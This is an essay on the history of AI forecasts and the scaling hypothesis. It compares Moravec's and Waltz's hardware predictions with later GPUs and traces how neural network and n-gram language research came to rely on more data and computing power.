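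Moravec calculated that firing people and giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the sites would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, an advantage of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still be better off. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, and worked out a simple model. In the model, 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, and computing power for a given price doubles every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, which takes twenty doublings, or twenty years.

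| Researchers who keep their jobs | Computing power for each, compared with the original plan | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. He saw AI as repeating evolution by trial and error, and thought the field needed many people trying because many contributions depend on luck. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials required, the cost of each, and the effect of adding researchers. He added that if extra researchers were always equally productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap and then hire millions of people.

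Hanson also observed that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because progress there seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec agreed that human intuition requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the work of acquiring it. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that larger AI systems would need far more experiments and data than anyone had yet gathered, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them.

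Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. Moravec began by claiming that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and ended by claiming only that computing power was the main bottleneck under the conditions of 1998. The difference affects the dates, because he estimated that the largest supercomputers would exceed the power of a brain within about a decade, while affordable machines would take until the 2020s. He did foresee that the gap might close if Microsoft or another company decided to give its researchers much more computing power. Companies later did so on a scale that neither man discussed.

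### Dates for hardware and dates for intelligence

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals in four stages, and in 1991 he gave each stage a decade. He predicted that between 2000 and 2010 robots would have "the brain power of a reptile, and the personality of a washing machine". They would be able to do many chores, but only by following fixed programs.

From 2010 to 2020 robots would learn like small mammals. Their programs would give a weight to each of several ways to do a step, and the robot would prefer the one with the highest weight. If it kept hitting its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef with its right hand, a "pain" program would lower the weight for that hand until the robot used its left. From 2020 to 2030 robots would rehearse tasks in a simulation of their surroundings, which might make them as smart as monkeys. Between 2030 and 2040 manufacturers would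 add reasoning programs that the rest of the AI industry had been perfecting, and the robots would then have most human abilities. In 2000 he estimated that the four stages would need 5,000, 100,000, 5 million and 100 million MIPS.

Moravec dated his forecasts for computing power separately from those for machine intelligence, and mostly earlier. Kirkus Reviews quotes his forecast for intelligence in *Mind Children*: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." In *Robot* (1999), according to the publisher's description, he predicted that machines would reach the human level by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

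| Text | Computing power to match a brain | Human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | Common by 2038 |
| Moravec, 1991 | Before 2041 | 2030 to 2040 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers before 2030 | All human skills by about 2050 |
| Moravec, 1999 | About 2030, as he recalled in 2004 | 2040 |
| Scientific American, 2008 | 2028 to 2038 | 2040 |

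The forecasts for human-level machines hardly changed in twenty years, but the early robots fell behind schedule. Moravec's slides for a talk, *Robots*, placed general-purpose robots with lizard-level minds in 2020. The 2008 article still gave the date as "perhaps by 2010", only two years away, and raised the estimate of a lizard's computing power from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS.

### Did he predict human-level AI for 2010?

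*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Gwern objected in the comments that Moravec had forecast only cheap hardware for the 2020s and treated it as a condition for serious research, without predicting how long that research would take. Yudkowsky replied that this was Moravec's position in 1998, and that Moravec might have revised an earlier, worse forecast after seeing ten more years pass.

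The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then quoted the sentence from *Mind Children* that seemed to be the source of the claim. In it, Moravec put the needs of a humanlike machine at 10 trillion operations per second. If progress continued at the same pace, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found predictions that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in forty years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty.

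Yudkowsky was wrong about the 2010 date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec gave that date for a supercomputer, and his 1988 book already put robots with human intelligence decades later. The suggestion that he had revised his view by 1998 therefore does not justify Yudkowsky's claim. Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world some time between 2010 and 2030, but that range also starts too early. Yudkowsky's complaint would better fit Moravec's 1976 essay, in which Moravec expected affordable human equivalence within ten years.

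Moravec's recollections of his predictions are no more reliable than other people's summaries. In 2004 he remembered having predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but the price in the book is $1,000. A fair test of the prediction has to use the book's figure, which is harder to meet.

### How the hardware dates turned out

Moravec forecast that a computer capable of 10 trillion operations per second would be available for $10 million before 2010. Virginia Tech met that forecast in 2004 with a $6 million cluster. The cluster did not lead to machine intelligence, but Moravec had expected the owners of such machines to use them for physics.

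His forecast of the same power for $1,000 by 2030 came true at least 13 years early, if a graphics card counts as a computer. Nvidia launched the GTX 1080 Ti in March 2017 for $699, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 20 Series* (2018) lists it at 11.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

The higher target of 1998, 100 trillion for $1,000, depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia launched the RTX 2080 Ti in September 2018 at a list price of $999, although early buyers had to pay around $1,200, as GamesBeat reported in *You can get an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card for $999*. General inflation since 1998 more than covers the difference. The card has special circuits, called tensor cores, for multiplying blocks of numbers, which its predecessor lacked, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored*. The specifications in the University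 of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti* give these peak speeds:

| Precision | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 13.4 |
| 16-bit numbers, with 32-bit running totals | 53.8 |
| 16-bit numbers throughout | 107.6 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 215.2 |

About $1,000 therefore first bought 100 trillion operations per second in 2018, with numbers accurate to about three decimal digits. Low precision is reasonable here because Moravec's yardstick was detecting edges in images, and eight bits are usually enough to record a pixel's brightness. At 32 bits, the 2018 card reached only an eighth of the target and performed fewer operations per second for each dollar of its list price than the 2017 card.

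This result differs from what Moravec had in mind, which was a general-purpose computer. Ordinary processors had fallen behind his curve, going from about 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10,000 in 2008. They doubled every 2.3 years, while his curve had them doubling every year. In the 1998 exchange, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had suggested that cheap specialised hardware could reach the same computing power sooner. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example but thought its advantage might be fleeting, though his date held only because of it.

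The RTX 2080 Ti also differs from Moravec's brain-equivalent computer in memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds about one byte, so the computer needed 100 million megabytes. He thought a machine with much less memory for its speed could run only small programs. The card has 11,264 megabytes, almost 9,000 times too little, so hardware meeting his full specification had not arrived in 2018.

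### The order of abilities

As of December 2026, Moravec's dates for human-level intelligence, 2030 to 2050, are still in the future, but the order in which he expected abilities to appear can already be tested. In the 1998 paper he compared human skills to a landscape slowly flooded by computing power. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find the skills on the peaks easy only because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

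This picture has proved accurate for mathematics and physical work. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, while a household robot that can do almost any simple chore, which Moravec had expected by 2010, is still not an ordinary product. The picture has been inaccurate for conversation, which a machine needs for much of social interaction, because computers could converse fluently in writing long before they could tidy a kitchen.

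His four stages have proved less accurate. Moravec thought that symbols mean nothing to a program until it has a model of the physical world, so he expected general reasoning to come last, built on skills that robots had acquired by seeing and moving. Instead, language systems learned to reason about a wide range of subjects mostly from text, without going through the lizard, mouse and monkey stages.

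In 1991 Moravec included neural networks among the 1980s fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. In 1998 he still thought robots would do better with learning methods designed for particular situations, because the brain's many slow components forced it into solutions that a fast processor could avoid.

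## 1986 to 2006: neural networks short of computing power and data

Neural networks, which Moravec dismissed in 1991, had come back into favour around 1986. Their revival depended on backpropagation, which made networks of several layers trainable by tracing errors backwards from the output to each weight. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told its history in a 2012 online course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams found the method in 1981, unaware that Paul Werbos had described a version in 1974. They dropped it when it did badly on the first problem they tried. Hinton returned to it in 1985, and the three published a convincing demonstration the next year.

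In 2020 Gwern credited "a few pioneers in connectionism" with the scaling hypothesis, the view that scaling simple networks far enough would make them intelligent. The best evidence for this claim is what connectionists wrote at the time. They often complained about slow computers, and some estimated how much faster computers needed to be, but they rarely predicted what a larger network could do by a given year.

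The main text of the revival was *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published in 1986. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert (1988), a critic at MIT, described them as confident that networks of neuron-like units would provide universal mechanisms of intelligence, though they thought they had further to go than Newell believed he had with his rule-based programs. By this account, they predicted which approach would succeed but did not name a year or an amount of computing power.

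### A Pentagon estimate of the gap

In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, commissioned a review of neural network research, published as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Its panels, directed by Bernard Widrow of Stanford, heard roughly 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. They measured a network by its number of connections and a machine by how many connections it could process per second. Processing each connection takes one multiplication and one addition, so one connection per second corresponds to 2 FLOP/s.

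| System | Connections stored | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million |
| Hardware expected in five or six years | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Human brain | 100 trillion | 10,000 trillion |

The panels' estimate of the brain's speed is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 estimate. It implies that every connection carries 100 signals per second, whereas Carlsmith later put the rate at one per second at most. The panels estimated that simulators of the time processed roughly 10 million connections per second and that a fly processed a billion. They thought researchers would be very pleased to match a fly or a bee.

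The panels forecast that new kinds of chips, some linked by the thousand, would reach a trillion connections per second by about 1994. Such hardware would still be 10,000 times slower than a brain and hold a ten-thousandth as many connections, and the panels did not say when hardware would match the brain. The forecast was too optimistic for the computers most researchers used. According to Moravec, AI researchers had about 500 MIPS each in 1998, about two thousand times less than a trillion operations per second. This comparison is rough because the panels were counting specialised hardware.

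The panels had no estimate of training compute, so nobody could turn the hardware forecast into a date for any particular ability. They warned that too little was known about how training time would grow in networks large enough for real problems, and that training might take as much time and human effort as conventional programming. The available theory covered networks with modest numbers of units, but researchers wanted networks with millions.

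The panels reviewed 77 applications and found only four in practical use, all on personal computers. In a typical experiment, Terrence Sejnowski developed a network to tell metal cylinders from rocks on the sea floor by sonar. The network had 60 inputs and at most 24 units in its middle layer. After training on 104 examples, it correctly classified 90 per cent of another 104.

None of these applications needed more power than existing simulators could supply, which seems to contradict the panels' conclusion that hardware was holding the field back. The panels explained that developers had little funding and mostly used cheap personal computers, so they built applications that could run on them. This explanation is plausible and resembles Moravec's account of AI research at 1 MIPS. But small networks could not show that larger ones would do better.

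The panels warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", as it had between 1960 and 1980. The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988 DARPA committed $33 million for 17 months, less than half the suggested yearly rate, and planned to review the results before deciding whether to spend more, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

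### Waltz's dates

David Waltz, who worked for Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) started from a Connection Machine that cost about $4 million and processed 3.6 × 10¹² bits per second. According to an estimate he took from the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, the brain was twenty million times faster. Waltz set a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer. That would buy five Connection Machines, and the brain would still be four million times faster than all five together. DARPA was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. Waltz calculated that if progress continued at that rate, $20 million would buy the brain's processing power by 2012.

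Memory would take longer. Waltz estimated the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes. That much memory would have cost $20 trillion in 1988, about ten times the US national debt. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the cost would fall a millionfold in another thirty years, to $20 million in about 2017.

Waltz's date for processing power is close to that of Moravec, who expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010. But Waltz's estimate of the brain's speed was more than 200,000 times Moravec's, if one operation handles 32 bits. He reached a similar date because he started from a machine with more processing power for its price and assumed faster progress. The agreement between their dates is therefore weak evidence for either estimate.

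Waltz's 2012 date was also too early. In 2017, $20 million would have bought about 28,600 of Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards at the list price, without the rest of the computer. By the same conversion, the cards could process about 10¹⁹ bits per second, a seventh of his target.

Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part. He thought understanding the mind, gathering the knowledge and writing the software would take until well after 2017. Even with suitable hardware and initial structure, a machine might need twenty years of experience to reach adult competence, as people do, and researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment. The machine would have to learn much of its structure, because programmers could never write such a large system by hand. But he expected the learning methods of the time to produce only parts of a mind.

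Waltz thought it very unlikely that a large, randomly connected network could learn the organisation of a whole brain. He argued that infants are already highly organised at birth, and that at two months they show surprise when objects seem to pass through each other. He believed that AI needed far more computing power and a great deal of learning, but he rejected the scaling hypothesis's central claim that a simple network would learn the rest.

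W. Daniel Hillis, a founder of Thinking Machines, was more willing to imagine intelligence emerging from simple rules. His essay in the same issue of *Daedalus* described an artificial mind that people would teach like a child, but he called it a dream and admitted that he was "propelled more by hope than by the probability of success". In a much later interview on Web of Stories, he recalled that people had used the Connection Machine for neural networks but that it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". Waltz had written in 1988 that the machine could run such networks efficiently, but he was comparing it with ordinary computers. By the time of the interview, Hillis could compare it with the machines on which large networks eventually succeeded.

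### The digit network of 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and measured separately what faster computers, newer methods and more data would have contributed.

The original network had 9,760 adjustable parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group trained it on the whole set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5 per cent.

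Karpathy's figures are enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. Processing one image takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about twice as much again. This gives

23 × 7,291 images × 64,000 × 2 × 3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Training ResNet-152, the image network in Carlsmith's example, took more than 100 million times as much.

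Karpathy believed that the original images were lost, so he took the same number of images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to the original size. He also had to guess some details of the design. His copy made 82 errors on the test digits, which he used as the baseline for his comparisons. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The extra speed let him try one change after another, though it did not in itself make the network more accurate.

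| Version | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error | 87 |
| With a newer rule for adjusting weights as well | 72 |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel as well | 43 |
| With dropout and a newer unit function as well | 32 |
| 1989 method with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the newer methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them. Together, the newer methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, whereas training on about seven times as many images removed a third. Small differences, such as the one between 82 and 87, may be due to chance.

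The contributions of method, data and computing power are harder to separate than the table suggests. More than half of the improvement from newer methods came when Karpathy shifted the images, which created more training data from the existing set. All the newer methods together also needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. The run with 50,000 images went through them 100 times. That was about thirty times as much work as the original training and would have taken the Sun workstation about three months. A larger dataset would have helped LeCun's group, as Karpathy says, but they would also have needed a faster computer to make much use of it.

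Some later inventions would not have helped. Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, a more recent design, but could not get it to match the older one at this size. He noted that several other well-known improvements matter only in much larger networks. After the easy changes he ran out of improvements, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

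### The case against larger networks

Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky had long been the best-known critics of neural networks. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) analysed networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network outputs "yes" if the sum of its weighted inputs passes a threshold. It cannot learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, because if each input alone passes the threshold, both together will too. Networks with more layers can solve this problem, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that DARPA largely abandoned the field after the criticism.

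In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert warned that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. Papert made a related objection in *One AI or Many?* He complained that connectionists went straight from experiments on small groups of simulated neurons to discussing how a person can walk and think at the same time. He also argued that even if all intelligence used one basic mechanism, that mechanism would not explain particular abilities, just as the origin of life does not explain a tiger's stripes. Papert admitted to some hostility towards the field, but his caution was reasonable in 1988, because researchers had tested most networks on small problems and DARPA's own panels did not know how training time would grow.

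In the 1990s, many researchers moved to support vector machines. These compare a new example with selected training examples and combine the similarities using a single layer of learned weights. Training selects the boundary with the widest margin between the categories. In his 2012 lecture, Hinton explained that these machines took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. He thought they suited problems with fewer than about a hundred measurements per example, where the main difficulty is separating a simple pattern from noise. Images and speech have far more measurements and a complicated structure, which a network with several layers can learn to represent.

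The lecture also describes a written bet from 1995 between Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet against this, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Neither man bet on computing power, but Hinton judged that both had been wrong, because the real limits were small computers and small datasets.

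Other researchers studied how learning methods would cope with larger problems. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs published a way to extrapolate learning curves, which predicts a program's error on a large training set from its results on smaller ones. Its purpose was to help choose a program for a particular task. LeCun and colleagues argued in 1998 that programs for reading documents would improve by relying more on learning and less on hand-designed rules. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Yoshua Bengio and LeCun argued that methods with few layers, such as support vector machines, would cope badly with the complicated problems of AI. Neither of the two later papers gave a date for human-level AI.

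In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern asks which graph should have persuaded people in the 1990s, and cannot recall any performance graph for connectionism. The curves of Cortes and colleagues come close, but they show progress on single tasks. Gwern argues that while computers are slow and datasets small, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, so the methods that would gain most from scale look worst, attract little money and never get the many trials they need. Karpathy's experiment fits this account. A 1989 workstation could have run the improved digit network in less than two weeks, but finding the improvements would have taken many such runs.

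### What Hinton blamed, then and later

Hinton's best-known explanation of what went wrong in the 1980s is a list of four faults, which University of Waterloo course slides from 2019 attribute to him. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, the researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of non-linearity (the function that a unit applies to its total input). The last two faults are matters of method, so only half of the list supports the view that networks simply needed more computing power and data.

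Poorly chosen weights and the older unit functions both weaken the error signal as backpropagation carries it through the layers. If the weights halve the signal at each layer, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and the weights furthest from the output hardly change. The older unit functions level off for large inputs, so a unit in that range passes back almost no signal. These faults matter most in networks with many layers. In Karpathy's four-layer copy of the digit network, changing the unit function alone brought no substantial improvement.

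The numbers on the list are rough estimates. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton said that the computers had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. These factors depend on which later success one compares with the 1980s. In 2022, Karpathy estimated that the largest image datasets had roughly 100,000 times as many images as the 1989 dataset.

While neural networks still performed poorly, Hinton put more of the blame on the learning method. An undated University of Toronto slide from one of his tutorials, *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, lists three problems: the method needs labelled data, it is very slow in networks with several hidden layers, and it can get stuck in poor solutions. The slide presents the long training time as a fault of the method and does not list slow computers as a problem.

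Hinton also estimated how large a network computer vision would need. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, the undated abstract of a talk, he wrote that the human object recognition system has about a trillion synapses and that computer vision would probably need a similar number of parameters. He did not predict when networks would reach that size. He concluded from the estimate that networks would have to learn useful features from unlabelled images, as the brain does. In 2006 he and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train deep networks if the starting weights were well chosen. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, the abstract of another talk, he proposed finding such weights by training on unlabelled data first.

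In a 2019 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed on VoiceTube, Hinton said that he and his colleagues had blamed their algorithms, and that he had long thought they should be learning from unlabelled data. The problem turned out to be mainly one of scale, he said, "but we didn't really know that then". This recollection is more credible than most because Hinton was giving up credit for foresight, and because it agrees with his earlier slide and abstracts. If it is accurate, Hinton was not among the pioneers who held the scaling hypothesis in the 1980s.

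## 1985 to 2009: more data against better algorithms in language research

Researchers working on speech and translation had a large supply of training data that nobody had to label, which Hinton and LeCun lacked in the 1980s. A program that learns to predict the next word of a text can check its guess against the word that follows. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek began using text this way in the 1970s to recognise speech, and IBM colleagues later did the same for translation. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette's *Web as Corpus* (2003) credits the success of this approach in speech recognition with leading language researchers back to data.

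### How IBM replaced rules with counts

The older approach was for linguists to write down the rules of a language. This is a huge job. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, mention a grammar of English that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still informal and incomplete. IBM's speech group treated the task as a problem of probability instead. Given a recording A, the program looks for the words W with the highest value of

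P(W) × P(A | W).

P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce those sounds, and P(W) is the probability that anybody would say those words. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so the program can use only P(W) to choose which one to write. A program that estimates P(W) is called a language model.

For translation from French, the French sentence takes the place of the recording, and the program looks for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. IBM's translation programs learned the word probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. A patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) at Google describes the procedure. Without being taught any French grammar, the program estimates which words correspond in a pair of sentences, uses those matches to estimate how often "hello" becomes "bonjour", and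 then uses the new estimates to match the words again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

IBM's language models were n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, by counting. In the counts that Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Language Models*, used for teaching, "please close the" occurs 13,951 times, and the next word is "door" in 3,380 of them. A four-word model therefore gives

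P(door | please close the) = 3,380 / 13,951 ≈ 0.24.

"Please close the first" never occurs, so the same calculation gives "first" a probability of zero. The model would then treat "please close the first window" as impossible, although it is good English. To avoid this, programmers use smoothing, which gives some probability to sequences that the text does not contain. One way is to back off, which means dropping the earliest word and looking up "close the first" instead.

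More text makes such gaps rarer, which is what the saying "there is no data like more data" means in practice. People usually trace it to a 1985 remark by Robert Mercer, who worked on speech and translation at IBM. The usual source is *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005), an essay in which his colleague Jelinek recalled the remark two decades later. Jelinek is famous for saying that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. In a mailing-list post, Cox (2010) traced that remark to a 1988 paper that may never have appeared in print, and noted that Jelinek acknowledged it in 2004 with some qualifications. Both sayings are therefore weak evidence of what IBM's researchers believed in the 1980s. Neither mentions computing power or a date for intelligent machines.

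### Banko and Brill's billion words

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted to build a better grammar checker and had to choose between improving the algorithm and collecting more data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), they tested the effect of more data on ten sets of words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The program gets a sentence with the word hidden and has to choose the right one from the set. Any well-edited text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label them by hand.

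Earlier researchers had trained such programs on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested the programs on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of training. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, and was still rising at a billion words.

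The continued gains from more text were not obvious from small experiments. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), starts with a plot of accuracy for up to a million words, in which the curve seems to level off. A curve that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in text always looks like this on an ordinary scale, because each equal gain needs ten times as much text as the one before.

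The companion paper compared five learning methods. One mostly just recorded which of the confusable words had appeared most often between each pair of neighbouring words. If a pair had not appeared in the training text, the method used the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and finally chose whichever confusable word was most common overall. With one million words of training text, it was among the best of the five. With 10 million, it beat all the others trained on one million. When all five were trained on a billion words, it was the worst.

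These experiments are better evidence against choosing algorithms on small datasets than against working on algorithms, although people often cite them as proof that data matters more. The methods still performed differently at a billion words, but their ranking had changed, so a researcher who compared them at a million words would have picked a bad one.

Banko and Brill also tried to get the benefit of a billion words without needing the correct answer for each one. They trained ten versions of a program on a million labelled words, then ran them on further text with the answers hidden. They kept the cases where all ten versions agreed and retrained the program on those answers.

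| Training text | Accuracy on then/than | Accuracy on among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million words labelled by the program | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus 100 million | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Training on a thousand times as much text with correct answers removed two thirds of the errors on "then" and "than" and nearly half of those on "among" and "between". When the program trained on its own answers instead, accuracy rose a little and then fell. Banko and Brill suspected that the cases on which all ten versions agreed were not typical of the language. Somebody would therefore have to pay for labels for most tasks. The two estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost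 $15 million at $10 an hour, or $2 million if software could find all the likely mistakes for people to correct.

Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, an informative word was present but had never appeared in the training text, so more data might have helped. In another 42 per cent, the nearby words did not show which word was correct. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, "your king" would also look normal to a program that sees only a few neighbouring words. They wrote that more data would not fix such errors.

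The steady rise could not continue for ever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. In 1993, Cortes and colleagues had already used curves that level off. In 2017, researchers who measured learning curves for neural networks found power laws, in which error shrinks by a constant proportion for each tenfold increase in data.

### Two trillion words at Google

Franz Och worked on statistical translation at the University of Southern California before Google hired him in 2004. He recalled in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that his university team's few machines took days to translate a single test sentence. "We were CPU-constrained, RAM-constrained," he said. He expected Google's data centres to advance the work by several years overnight. Och had made his career at Google by the time he gave this account, but it fits what his group did there.

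*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat, Och and colleagues, 2007) reported language models built from up to two trillion words and containing up to 300 billion different n-grams. It compared two ways of smoothing. The more refined one, Kneser-Ney, subtracts a little from every count and redistributes it among sequences that the text does not contain. When it backs off to a shorter sequence, it uses the number of different words a word has followed, not just how common the word is. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it a low probability after any other word.

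The group called its crude method Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing, the program looks up the shorter one and multiplies its relative frequency by 0.4. If the shorter one is missing too, it multiplies by 0.4 again. The results are not true probabilities, because they do not add up to one. This saves a great deal of work, since the program never has to adjust all the other scores to reach that total, and each of many machines can calculate its own share. Brants and colleagues found that Kneser-Ney gave better translations on small collections, but that Stupid Backoff nearly caught up as the text grew. The crude method also made it practical to use collections on which Kneser-Ney required very heavy computation.

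Jeff Dean, one of the five, gave more details in the slides for a talk, *A Behind-the-Scenes Tour*. In translation from Arabic to English, each doubling of the text reliably added about half a point to the BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many phrases it shares with human translations. At that rate, ten more points would take twenty doublings, or about a million times as much text, so a group that started with a trillion words would need 10¹⁸.

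### The general lesson of 2009

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, turned this experience into general advice in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". Pereira (2009) summarised their argument on Google's research site, saying that researchers should stop trying to write "extremely elegant theories" and accept that language is complicated, and that large amounts of data were the best help they had. The title plays on the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay about the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in the natural sciences.

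Halevy and colleagues thought that data would solve some problems better than others. They attributed the success of speech recognition and translation to the examples people already produce by transcribing and translating for their own purposes. These examples show exactly what the machine should do, and many other tasks lack a similar supply.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* therefore advises researchers to learn from unlabelled data, which is far more plentiful than labelled data, and to choose a nonparametric model. Such a model grows with the data and keeps its details, as a table of n-grams does, instead of summarising the data in a fixed number of parameters. The advice about unlabelled data has held up very well, because today's language models learn mostly from ordinary text. But those models are neural networks with a fixed number of weights, so they summarise text in the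 way the article advised against.

### What more counting could not cure

James Curran and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh tested Banko and Brill's conclusion within a year. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), they used 1.145 billion words of news to study how much text it takes to learn how common a single word is. They calculated each word's frequency after every 5 million words and compared it with the figure for the whole collection.

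Estimates for very common words such as "the" were mostly within 10 per cent of their final figures after the first 5 million words. The estimate for "speculation" took about 800 million words to get that close. The estimate for "tightness" never settled, although the word occurred 2,652 times. If those occurrences had been scattered at random, chance would seldom have shifted the final figure by more than about 4 per cent. But words occur in bursts. A word appears repeatedly in one writer's work or one news story, then disappears for months. Curran and Osborne concluded that large collections require more work on statistical models.

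Their result limits how widely Banko and Brill's applies but does not contradict it. Curran and Osborne left the newspapers in their original order, to imitate the way people collect text, while Banko and Brill drew sentences at random from all their sources. A program can also choose correctly between "then" and "than" without knowing exactly how common either word is. Curran and another colleague had found that more text improved the automatic construction of a thesaurus, a much harder task.

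A more basic limit comes from the number of possible word sequences. Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, estimated that English has about 100,000 different words, which gives 10¹⁰ possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples. The same arithmetic gives 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most 10¹² of them. Most possible sequences are nonsense, so the real shortage is smaller, but it remains. Google's model of more than a trillion words contained 45.6 billion different five-word sequences, and Dean reported that two thirds of them had occurred only once. Leaving those out made the translations worse, so even the rarest sequences were useful, and new sentences would keep containing others that were missing from the model.

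An n-gram table cannot fill these gaps by analogy. In the table, "shut the gate" and "close the door" share only the word "the", so data about one phrase does not help with the other. The table also cannot account for anything outside its window of a few words.

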